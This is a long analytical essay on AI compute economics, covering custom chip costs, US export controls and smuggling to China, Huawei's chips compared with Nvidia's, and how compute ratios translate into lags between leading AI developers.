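Together, the two drawbacks shrink an advantage of 60 percent to 7 percent. Design costs reduce it further. If designing the chip costs $2 billion, a developer that saves 37.5 cents on each dollar must replace $5.3 billion of data-centre spending to break even. If it replaces $50 billion, the design cost hardly matters, and in the best case the developer still gets 1.5 times the compute per dollar.

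Half is a reasonable estimate of the accelerators' share of the cost for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia's revenue is about $25 billion per gigawatt, and the industry estimate quoted earlier puts the total cost of a gigawatt at about $50 billion. With Vera Rubin, Nvidia's revenue rises to $40 billion per gigawatt. If everything else still costs $25 billion, Nvidia's share is 62 percent of the total, and avoiding its margin would multiply compute per dollar by almost 1.9. To gain that much, the developer would also have to replace, at cost, the ordinary processors and networking included in the $40 billion.

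The reported figures for TPUs suggest a smaller but still considerable gain. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys Google 2.5 times as much performance in a TPU v6e as in an Nvidia GB300, so equivalent chips cost Google 40 percent as much. With other costs unchanged, the data centre costs $70 instead of $100, and Google gets 1.43 times the compute per dollar. An outside customer who pays 30 percent less for TPUs than for Nvidia's GPUs would spend $85 and get 1.18 times the compute per dollar. On these rough numbers, Google gets about 21 percent more compute per dollar than a customer for its own chips.

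### Buying a chip company or its technology

A developer that does not want to wait years for its own chip design could buy a company that already has one. The largest recent deal of this kind was Nvidia's licensing agreement with Groq in December 2025, though the buyer there was a chip company. The National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal* gives reported values of roughly $17 billion and $20 billion.

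The licence was non-exclusive, so Groq can in principle license the same technology to others. It still sells cloud computing, and in August it announced that it was raising $350 million, partly from Nvidia, according to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*. But losing its founder and operating chief to Nvidia has probably made Groq a weaker competitor, so the deal may have reduced the choice of suppliers.

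AI developers, however, have gained another way to use Groq's design. By August, Nvidia had a complete Groq-based system in production. Nvidia said the system generated nearly four times as many tokens per second as the next best alternative on one benchmark. The first customer was to be Nebius, a cloud company that rents out computing. If OpenAI or Anthropic had bought Groq for the same price, it could have kept the design for its own models, and its rivals might have had to do without it.

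### Selling or keeping a chip ten times better

Suppose an AI developer invents a chip that does ten times as much useful work as any other, with the same amount of silicon, memory, packaging and electricity. Designing such a chip is much harder than speeding up the arithmetic alone. The developer can sell the chip or keep it for its own use.

The developer's choice depends on how many chips it can make. Industry estimates put TSMC's packaging capacity at more than 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. A newcomer's best chance is to get part of that increase of about 121,000 wafers a month, although existing customers have probably reserved most of it. If the developer got a tenth of the increase, it would have about 5 percent of TSMC's 2027 packaging capacity.

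For round numbers, suppose the entire capacity would otherwise produce $1,000 billion of ordinary AI chips a year. Five percent of that capacity would make $50 billion of ordinary chips, which would cost $12.5 billion to produce. If it made the new chips instead, for the same production cost, they would do as much work as $500 billion of ordinary ones. Suppose the developer sold them at half the usual price for that much compute, to persuade buyers to move their software. It would receive $250 billion and earn a profit of about $238 billion before design costs. That is about three quarters of Nvidia's current operating income.

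If the developer kept the chips instead, it would own 34 percent of the world's new AI computing capacity that year (500 / 1,450). The last column compares the developer's share with that of a rival that buys a fifth of all the ordinary chips.

| Share of packaging capacity | Yearly profit from selling | Share of new compute if kept | Compute relative to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $48 billion | 9% | 0.5 times |
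| 5% | $238 billion | 34% | 2.6 times |
| 10% | $475 billion | 53% | 5.6 times |

If the developer has only 1 percent of the capacity, even a tenfold improvement gives it less new compute than this rival, unless it also buys ordinary chips. The same improvement gives it more new compute than the rest of the world combined if it has 10 percent of the capacity.

A developer that wants compute above all would keep the chips. If it sold them at half price and spent the profit on ordinary chips, it would get back less than half the compute it had given up, and in a shortage it might not be able to buy even that much. If it could sell them at full price, it would get back nearly all the compute, but its customers would have the better chips.

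A chip shortage weakens Christiano's point that a new technology is worth more the more widely its owner can deploy it. A chip designer with more customers can normally have more chips made, but during a shortage TSMC makes the same number whoever uses them. Selling to rivals then spreads the chips among more companies without increasing the total, at least until new factories open.

The developer can also earn money from the chips without selling them, by running its own models on them and selling the results. With ten times as much compute per chip, it could charge less than any competitor for the same results, and the income would help pay for the next design. A company that only makes chips does not have this option, so premise 2 is more likely to hold for Nvidia than for an AI developer.

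The developer still has good reasons to sell some of its chips. Keeping them all would mean giving up $238 billion a year and paying about $50 billion more for buildings, power and other equipment. The developer also might not have enough customers to use that much compute. It could sell the surplus to banks and drug companies, which don't build frontier models. This would earn it part of the profit without helping its closest rivals much.

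The closest real example is Google's first TPU, which also had a more than tenfold advantage in running models. Google kept TPUs to itself for about three years before renting them out. It sells them more freely now, when their advantage over other chips is much smaller. This suggests that a developer with a tenfold lead would wait before selling.

### Limits on exclusion

TSMC would benefit from the better chip too, because the developer could afford to pay far more per wafer than Nvidia can. But a developer that tried to take over much of TSMC's capacity would be limited by contracts other customers had already signed, and it would be asking TSMC to depend on one customer and abandon many others.

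Suppliers work to avoid this kind of dependence. Banks that finance a data centre typically want a single tenant to commit to the whole building for many years. Nvidia has begun to guarantee smaller cloud companies a minimum income on part of their capacity, so they can borrow and still rent to many customers. In return, it receives part of the rent above the minimum. It had $32 billion of these agreements by November. It describes itself to cloud companies as "a neutral partner".

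A shortage also brings in new suppliers. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that TSMC's customers have begun to turn to other foundries and to separate packaging and testing companies. In October GlobalFoundries agreed to make one component of TSMC's packages in the United States under a five-year, $2 billion contract. Production will not increase substantially until the first half of 2028, so the contract will do little for a developer that needs chips in 2027.

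Rivals' own contracts protect them more quickly. Anthropic has agreements for TPUs, Trainium and AMD's chips, so a competitor trying to cut off its supply would have to interfere with several suppliers at once. Even buying up Nvidia's output alone for fiscal 2028 would cost around $740 billion, and Nvidia would have to break its promises to existing customers. Nvidia's recent behaviour suggests it would be reluctant to do so. It expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 percent to between 71 and 72 percent in the current quarter, partly because it is honouring old prices. On revenue of $130 billion, that fall would reduce gross profit by about $4 billion.

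Competition law restrains some methods of exclusion much more than others. American regulators can challenge a merger or an exclusive contract that leaves competitors without adequate supply. But since the Supreme Court's *Colgate* decision in 1919, courts have generally let companies choose their customers, with some exceptions for monopolists. So a developer that invented a better chip could probably refuse to sell it.

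The law is also slow. Soon after Nvidia announced the Groq deal, the US Justice Department began investigating whether Nvidia had structured it to avoid a merger review. About nine months later, in September 2026, the department had not reached a conclusion, and Nvidia already had its Groq-based system in production. The department would also have to establish whether computing for inference is a separate market, which would probably require detailed analysis, according to The National Law Review. People with knowledge of the inquiry told reporters that Nvidia might have to pay a fine but would probably not have to undo the deal.

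## How export controls divide the market

Governments can shut developers out of the chip market far more completely than private contracts do. Nvidia spent years asking the US government to let it sell more chips to Chinese companies, which wanted to buy them, but the government blocked sales of the best ones for national security reasons. Christiano allowed for something like this when he wrote that a new technology may stay within one country or coalition in wartime. The United States and China are not at war, but their developers have bought chips on very different terms since 2022.

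Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The controls don't explain all of this gap, because China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI and would probably buy fewer chips even in an open market. The controls don't give any leading American developer an advantage over the others, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can all buy chips that China cannot.

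### What the rules restrict

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the rules, which it says are meant to limit China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. The rules require export licences for accelerators and for the machines that make advanced chips. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), and extended its rules to more goods made outside the United States. Japan and the Netherlands have tightened their own limits on chipmaking technology, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), and ASML does not sell its most advanced scanners to China.

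For accelerators, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillion operations per second × bits in each number

An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. A designer could try to avoid this limit by splitting a large chip into smaller ones, so the rules also limit performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more.

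Both measures count arithmetic but not memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of about 2,400, less than a sixth of the H100's, but gave it 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, compared with 3.35 for the H100. The H20 can read the 70-gigabyte model described earlier in 17.5 milliseconds, while an H100 takes 21. The H20 was therefore faster than the H100 at answering a single user while complying with the limits, though it was far worse at training.

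### From the 2022 rules to the H200

| Date | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced accelerators and chipmaking machines |
| October 2023 | Density limit added; test of chip-to-chip link speed dropped |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and more chipmaking machines |
| January 2025 | AI diffusion rule; stricter customer checks for foundries |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, lifted in July |
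| May 2025 | Government shelves the diffusion rule |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 and similar chips |
| November 2026 | Controls on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad |

Several of these changes closed gaps that companies had found. The 2022 rules applied only to chips with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold in China versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links, until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped that test. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the January 2025 customer checks, which make it harder for a Chinese company to order chips from a foreign foundry through an intermediary.

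The AI diffusion rule would have divided the market much more widely. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers, with easy access for close allies and limits for most others. The Biden administration published it in January 2025, but the Trump administration shelved it in May. BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026, in a notice stating that the rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

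The Chinese government has also blocked sales since 2025. China had imported almost $18 billion of H20 chips before the United States imposed its licence requirement. When the United States lifted the requirement, Chinese regulators banned purchases of the chip, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

The H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, has had a similar history. President Trump agreed to its sale to China in December 2025. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions set in January: exports must not reduce supply to American customers, China may receive at most half as many chips as American customers buy for domestic use, and an independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States. Washington also collects a 25 percent tariff on them. The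 new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, but the B200 does not, because its TPP is about 36,000.

The US approved the sale of far more chips to China than China received. US chipmakers got permission to sell about 880,000 H200s and comparable chips to Chinese buyers, according to *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (The Korea Times, 2026). But in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under China's case-by-case import licences in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that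 each company could buy up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in October. On 17 November, it announced that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because $2.4 billion buys only 80,000 chips at $30,000 each.

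At the start of December 2026, American policy still allows H200 sales to China under case-by-case licences, but Nvidia is not using them. China cannot lawfully buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips or the newer Rubin generation, which is two generations ahead of the H200, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Trump has suggested Blackwell sales might follow in two or three years.

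Because of the shortage, these restrictions cost Nvidia little. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rules might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue next year. That is 6 to 8 percent of the $740 billion Nvidia expects to sell in fiscal 2028. But Nvidia expects to lose nothing, because other customers are waiting for the same production capacity.

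### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can use a chip without importing it by renting one in Malaysia and sending its work over the internet. For years BIS advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, since the cloud company shipped nothing to the customer. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that the US government might have left this gap open on purpose. Renting preserved American firms' market share, let the government see what Chinese companies were doing, and left it something to restrict later.

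Estimates of how much computing power China rents vary widely, and cloud companies do not publish the real figure. The Institute for Progress put remote access at 24 percent of China's AI computing power in October 2026, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Renting would then add about 32 percent to what China had from other sources (24 / 76). King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add more than 60 percent. S&P Global estimates that Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to The Korea Times.

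The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to end most of this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know provides more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. That is the capacity of about 750 H100s, a tiny amount for a frontier developer. The limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so a customer cannot avoid it by spreading its work among them. It also covers chips already installed (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres with such customers have 90 days to get a licence or drop them.

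BIS also introduced licence requirements for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. American companies can still send chips to their own data centres there if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates among these countries, with an exception for preapproved companies.

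The rule has at least three weaknesses. It does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the one that chooses videos for TikTok users, and TikTok's developer, ByteDance, also develops advanced AI models. The rule may also exceed BIS's legal powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress for a new law, apparently because it thought one was necessary. And BIS has few ways to control chip rental inside the United States, where supplying a data centre is not an export.

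Even so, the rule is already affecting business. One day after it took effect, a data-centre company that serves Alibaba gave up a $49 million land deal in Malaysia and forfeited its deposit. Operators in the region are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and some may have to cut prices. The freed capacity would go to whichever American developers rent it. This would widen the gap between the United States and China without favouring any one developer in advance.

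### Smuggled chips

People in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that some data-centre owners may instead smuggle their chips into China. Smuggling is already a large source of compute. Usually, a company outside China buys the chips and passes them on through intermediaries.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One of Epoch AI's two approaches used indictments and press investigations describing chips that left lawful supply chains. The other used reports on dealers inside China to gauge roughly how many chips reached the market. The two approaches gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000.

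The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations account for chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s. If investigators find 80 percent of smuggled chips, the total is about 375,000, but if they find 10 percent, it is 3 million. Epoch AI then reduces such figures because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. Estimates by the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk overlap with Epoch AI's, but ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both draw on the Center's work, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

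Trade records give some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggled chips supply 22 percent of China's AI computing power in 2026. Enforcement has been thin. The United States had only eight export-control officers working abroad in 2025, though it should have 20 by the end of 2026.

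ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, around an eighth of the world's total, counting legal imports, smuggled chips, rented capacity and domestic production. Domestic chips and rented capacity make up most of China's total.

### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, designs China's leading accelerators, the Ascend series. Its 2026 model, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor and different memory. The 950PR uses cheap, slow memory and handles the first stage of a request, when the model processes the user's text. The 950DT uses scarce HBM and handles generating the answer, which depends more on memory bandwidth. The Huawei figures in the table and both prices come from Epoch AI, and most of the other figures are Nvidia's specifications.

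| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | early 2026 | late 2026 | 2022 | 2025 |
| Trillion operations per second, 8-bit | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 2,000 | about 4,500 |
| Trillion operations per second, 4-bit | 2,000 | 2,000 | not available | 13,500 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 128 | 144 | 80 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 1.6 | 4.0 | 3.35 | 8.0 |
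| Approximate price | – | $20,000 | – | $40,000 |

Huawei's newest chip, the 950DT, does half as much 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's H100 from 2022, but slightly exceeds it on memory. A dollar spent on a B300 buys 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as a dollar spent on a 950DT, but about the same memory bandwidth. These per-dollar ratios are rough because the 950DT's price is an assumption. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, and developers probably get less of the advertised speed.

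Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's that of 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. The comparison excludes smaller Chinese designers, but also Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The 880,000 American chips that Washington approved for China would have at least matched the computing power of Huawei's output for the year.

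### Why equipment controls limit quantity more than design

Export controls on chipmaking machines limit how many good chips Huawei's suppliers can make, but do little to stop Huawei's engineers from designing them. SMIC, China's leading foundry, cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, so it prints fine patterns with older deep-ultraviolet machines. These must expose some layers of a chip several times, and each extra exposure takes machine time and adds another chance of error.

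SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. A designer can make up for this with larger dies, but large dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random, the share of dies without any is

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

Huawei's main chip of 2025, the 910C, had two dies of about 6.65 square centimetres each. The 950 has two of about 4 square centimetres each. If SMIC had 0.3 defects per square centimetre, an illustrative figure, 14 percent of the larger dies would work, compared with 30 percent of the smaller ones. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get nearly four times as many working dies per wafer. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, as a mature factory might have, the figures would be 51 and 67 percent, and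 a designer would have much less reason to choose the smaller die.

Some of the weakness of Huawei's individual chips results from limited manufacturing. Huawei could design larger dies, and it did when it had access to foreign manufacturing. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, and an examination of one 910C found high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

Huawei has also found ways to combine weak chips, but they use up more chips per system. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips closely enough to work on one task, more than five times the 72 GPUs in Nvidia's standard rack. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

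HBM is currently the tightest limit. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese memory makers can supply enough of it for about 240,000 950DTs in 2026. Huawei will make most of its other chips with slower memory or with stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. If it had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

The controls also limit the performance of each Chinese chip, and this will matter more as Chinese memory production grows. Nvidia can improve its chips with both denser transistors and larger packages, while Huawei has to rely mainly on packaging. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's per-chip advantage to reach about 17.5-fold on paper in 2027.

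### A lasting advantage or a separate Chinese industry

Supporters of the controls expect this gap to last. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire predicted that Huawei would produce 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. His prediction for 2026 has held up well. It assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips that year, which is more than now seems likely. In a Hudson Institute paper, David Feith argues that frontier AI increasingly benefits from scale, so a shortage of compute limits both the models China can train and the systems it can deploy. He cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

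Opponents of the controls expect them to create a competitor. Jensen Huang has long argued that they hand the Chinese market to Huawei, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, but others describe the same process. An article in American Affairs contends that competition over AI now drives China's effort to replace Nvidia, AMD and Intel with its own chips, made on Chinese machines. It adds that China did not always pursue self-reliance in semiconductors, because the supply chain was global and hard to enter.

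Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese companies concentrate on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical products partly because they have limited compute and capital. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) predicts that Chinese factories will generate valuable industrial data as they adopt AI. Open models that need little compute would let the factories adopt AI without the best chips, so even successful export controls might not prevent China from gaining an advantage in industry.

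Sales figures support Huang in part. After official exports of Nvidia's chips to China paused, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. But Beijing refused H20s and H200s that Washington was willing to let it buy. Chinese officials evidently want a domestic chip industry even when American chips are available, so relaxing the controls now would probably not win the market back. It is impossible to know whether China would have pushed as hard for its own chips without the 2022 rules.

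Huawei's chips do not yet seem to be a full substitute for Western ones. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, still used Western hardware to generate most of its models' output, and that using Huawei's chips had delayed the training of its next model.

If DeepSeek publishes a more efficient training method, American developers can use it too, so the ratio of their effective compute to DeepSeek's stays the same. The method helps DeepSeek more if it stays secret, or if the task needs only a fixed amount of effective compute and the method lets DeepSeek reach it.

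Both sides could be right about the next few years. Huawei nearly doubled its output in 2026 but still makes less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. By then Huawei plans to stack layers of logic to fit more transistors into the same area, and China may later produce its own advanced lithography machines. If both efforts succeed, the United States and its allies will lose their main means of limiting China's supply. If they fail, the gap in compute could keep growing well into the 2030s.

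## Why equal access does not give equal results

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay roughly the same prices for chips and receive them at roughly the same time. If prices and timing were exactly the same, better chips would leave the ratio between any two developers' compute unchanged, by the arithmetic behind premise 4. A developer that already had ten times as much compute as a rival would therefore keep that lead.

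### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, study what happens when a dollar spent on training buys a better model each year. They define "compute efficiency" as the relationship between what a developer spends on training compute and how well the resulting model performs. It rises when chips deliver more performance per dollar and when better algorithms need fewer operations to get the same result. Both happen at once, and the gains can be very large. The cost of training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93 percent accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

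The access effect lets more developers afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect gives each developer better performance for the same money. When the price of the classifier fell to $5, a student could train one, but a company that still had $1,000 to spend could train something much better.

Pilz and colleagues apply this to three groups. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies that train models on a limited budget, can spend a good deal but don't try to lead. Compute-limited actors include academics and individuals. For simplicity, Pilz and colleagues assume that each group's spending stays constant, that all groups benefit equally from efficiency gains, and that each can use only the models it trains itself. They also treat compute as the main factor in what a model can do.

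Under these assumptions, large investors reach every new capability first. Secondary actors reach it later and individuals later still, but by then the same efficiency gains have usually taken the large investors further. Since equal access is one of the assumptions, the large investors' advantage in this model comes entirely from their larger budgets.

Pilz and colleagues' model is conceptual, with curves that are not fitted to data, so it can't show how large a lead is or how long it lasts. Its assumptions also fail in ways that can widen or narrow the gap. Large investors have widened it by increasing their spending faster than others, and they may widen it further by developing chips and algorithms that they keep to themselves. But a company that could never train a leading model can rent access to one, or download one if its developer publishes it. This spreads capabilities without any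 new chips, though the competitor that provides rented access can end it.

### Ten units of compute against one

Suppose one developer has 10 units of compute and its rival has 1. Price-performance then doubles, and both replace all their chips, spending the same amount as before. The leader now has 20 units and the rival has 2. The ratio is still 10 to 1, but the gap has grown from 9 units to 18. If a project needs at least 15 units, the leader can now carry it out, but the rival still cannot.

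The lag is the time the follower needs to reach what the leader has already reached. If both developers' compute grows by the same factor every year, the follower's compute after *L* years is that factor raised to the power *L*, times what it has today. The follower reaches the leader's present level when this multiple equals the ratio between them, so

lag = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth factor)

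where ln is the natural logarithm. If compute doubles every two years, the yearly growth factor is about 1.41, and a ratio of 10 gives a lag of 2.303 / 0.347 = 6.6 years. If compute grows tenfold a year, the lag is one year.

| Yearly growth in compute | Lag at a ratio of 2 | Lag at a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41 times | 2 years | 6.6 years |
| 2.6 times | 9 months | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6 months | 1.7 years |
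| 10 times | 4 months | 1 year |
| 1,000 times | 5 weeks | 4 months |

The table's rate of 2.6 is the recent growth in the world's 8-bit compute, and OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. Tenfold growth is not far-fetched either, once better algorithms count as well as better and more numerous chips. Pilz and colleagues cite a study of image classification in which the compute needed for a given result halved every nine months, which is a factor of 2.5 a year. Combined with fourfold growth in compute, that makes 10. (Algorithms for language models may improve at a different rate, and developers don't share all of them, so not all of this growth is common to everyone.)

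A shorter lag does not mean the follower is closer in capability. Suppose for simplicity that every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a model's score on some test. A developer with ten times its rival's compute is then 10 points ahead, however fast both are growing. If compute doubles every two years, both gain 1.5 points a year, and the follower needs 6.6 years to reach the leader's current score. If compute grows tenfold a year, both gain 10 points a year, and the follower needs only one year. So a lag of a few months during very rapid progress can mean the same difference in capability as a lag of years at an ordinary pace.

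What a leader can do with its advantage still depends on the lag in calendar time. A leader that needs three years to build factories has enough time if the lag is 6.6 years, but if the lag is one year, its rival will have the same capability long before the factories open. An action that takes a week is possible in either case. Faster progress by everyone therefore weakens advantages that take a long time to exploit, but has little effect on those that can be used quickly.

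### Thresholds, ceilings and contests

A difference in capability matters most when the leader has passed a threshold that the follower has not. Language models sometimes improve abruptly at a task, such as adding three-digit numbers, after a small increase in compute. Pilz and colleagues expect that when efficiency gains first make a new capability possible, only the large investors will have it, and they may have a monopoly until others catch up.

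The leader's monopoly on a new capability lasts as long as its rival's lag. Suppose a capability needs 100 units of compute, and compute grows tenfold a year. A developer with 10 units gets the capability after one year, and a developer with 1 unit gets it after two. During the year between, the leader can do something its rival cannot do at all, whereas before and after that year it may only have somewhat better answers to the same questions. Nobody outside the field will notice a one-year monopoly on three-digit addition, but if the capability is breaking into most of the world's computer systems, a year may be more than enough time to do it.

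Ceilings on performance have the opposite effect. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, after which further improvement was worth very little and everyone else could catch up. A lead can also shrink gradually. Suppose a model's error rate halves with every tenfold increase in compute, and the leader makes 4 percent errors and the follower 8 percent. After both get ten times as much compute, the rates are 2 and 4 percent. The leader still has the same multiple of the follower's compute, but the gap in error rates has fallen from 4 percentage points to 2, and eventually users will hardly notice it.

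A small advantage can matter a great deal in a direct contest. A trading firm that is slightly faster than its competitors can take profits they would otherwise have made, even if all of them are fast. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep dominating such fields with only a marginal advantage. Cyberattack and defence may be partly like this. In answering ordinary questions, performance is probably closer to a ceiling, so extra compute helps less. A compute ratio that is harmless in one use of AI can therefore be serious in another.

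### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The actual compute ratios between the leading developers are much smaller than 10 to 1. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that five of them used for research, training and inference in December 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents. Each chip counts as its peak 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100, so Google's TPU v7 counts as 2.3. The last two columns are calculated from the median estimates, assuming that every developer's compute grows fourfold each year.

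| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% confidence interval | OpenAI's compute relative to it | Implied lag behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.0 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 1.1 | 1 month |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 1.5 | 3 months |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 1.8 | 5 months |
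| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 2.8 | 9 months |

It is unclear whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more compute. OpenAI has disclosed that the electrical capacity of its data centres reached 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but Google does not publish how much of its compute goes to DeepMind. DeepMind may well have been ahead. Epoch AI is much more confident that Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI.

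Ownership of AI compute, by contrast, is concentrated in five companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. Meta owned about 2.3 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide, which leaves around 7 million for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle combined.

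OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips under the cloud company that rents them out, so a ranking by ownership leaves out two of the three developers that use the most compute. Google's place in that ranking also greatly overstates DeepMind's strength. DeepMind used less than a third of Google's chips, because about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business and much of the rest serves products such as advertising and search. Meta's AI laboratory used less than half as much compute as Meta owned, because Meta also needs chips to choose what its users see.

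Ownership still matters because an owner can change how it uses its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google has about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation, after allowing a few months for installation. If Google gave all of them to DeepMind, DeepMind would have 2.3 times as much compute as OpenAI had in December 2025. Equal access to new chips would not prevent this, because Google already owns the chips it would use. It is unlikely in ordinary times, since Google would have to break its contracts with cloud customers and damage its most profitable products.

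The five leading developers' research groups in the table used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were operating. The rest ran recommender systems, smaller companies' models and other workloads. For a while, the leaders can therefore increase their compute faster than the chip supply grows by taking it from other uses. If two leading developers start with 20 percent of the total and their compute grows a third faster than the total, their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80 percent within five.

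After that, one developer can increase its share only if another's falls. The leaders' growth would also slow to that of the chip supply, which roughly tripled in 2025. If everyone in the table grew threefold a year instead of fourfold, Meta's implied lag would rise from five months to six, even though the compute ratio would stay the same.

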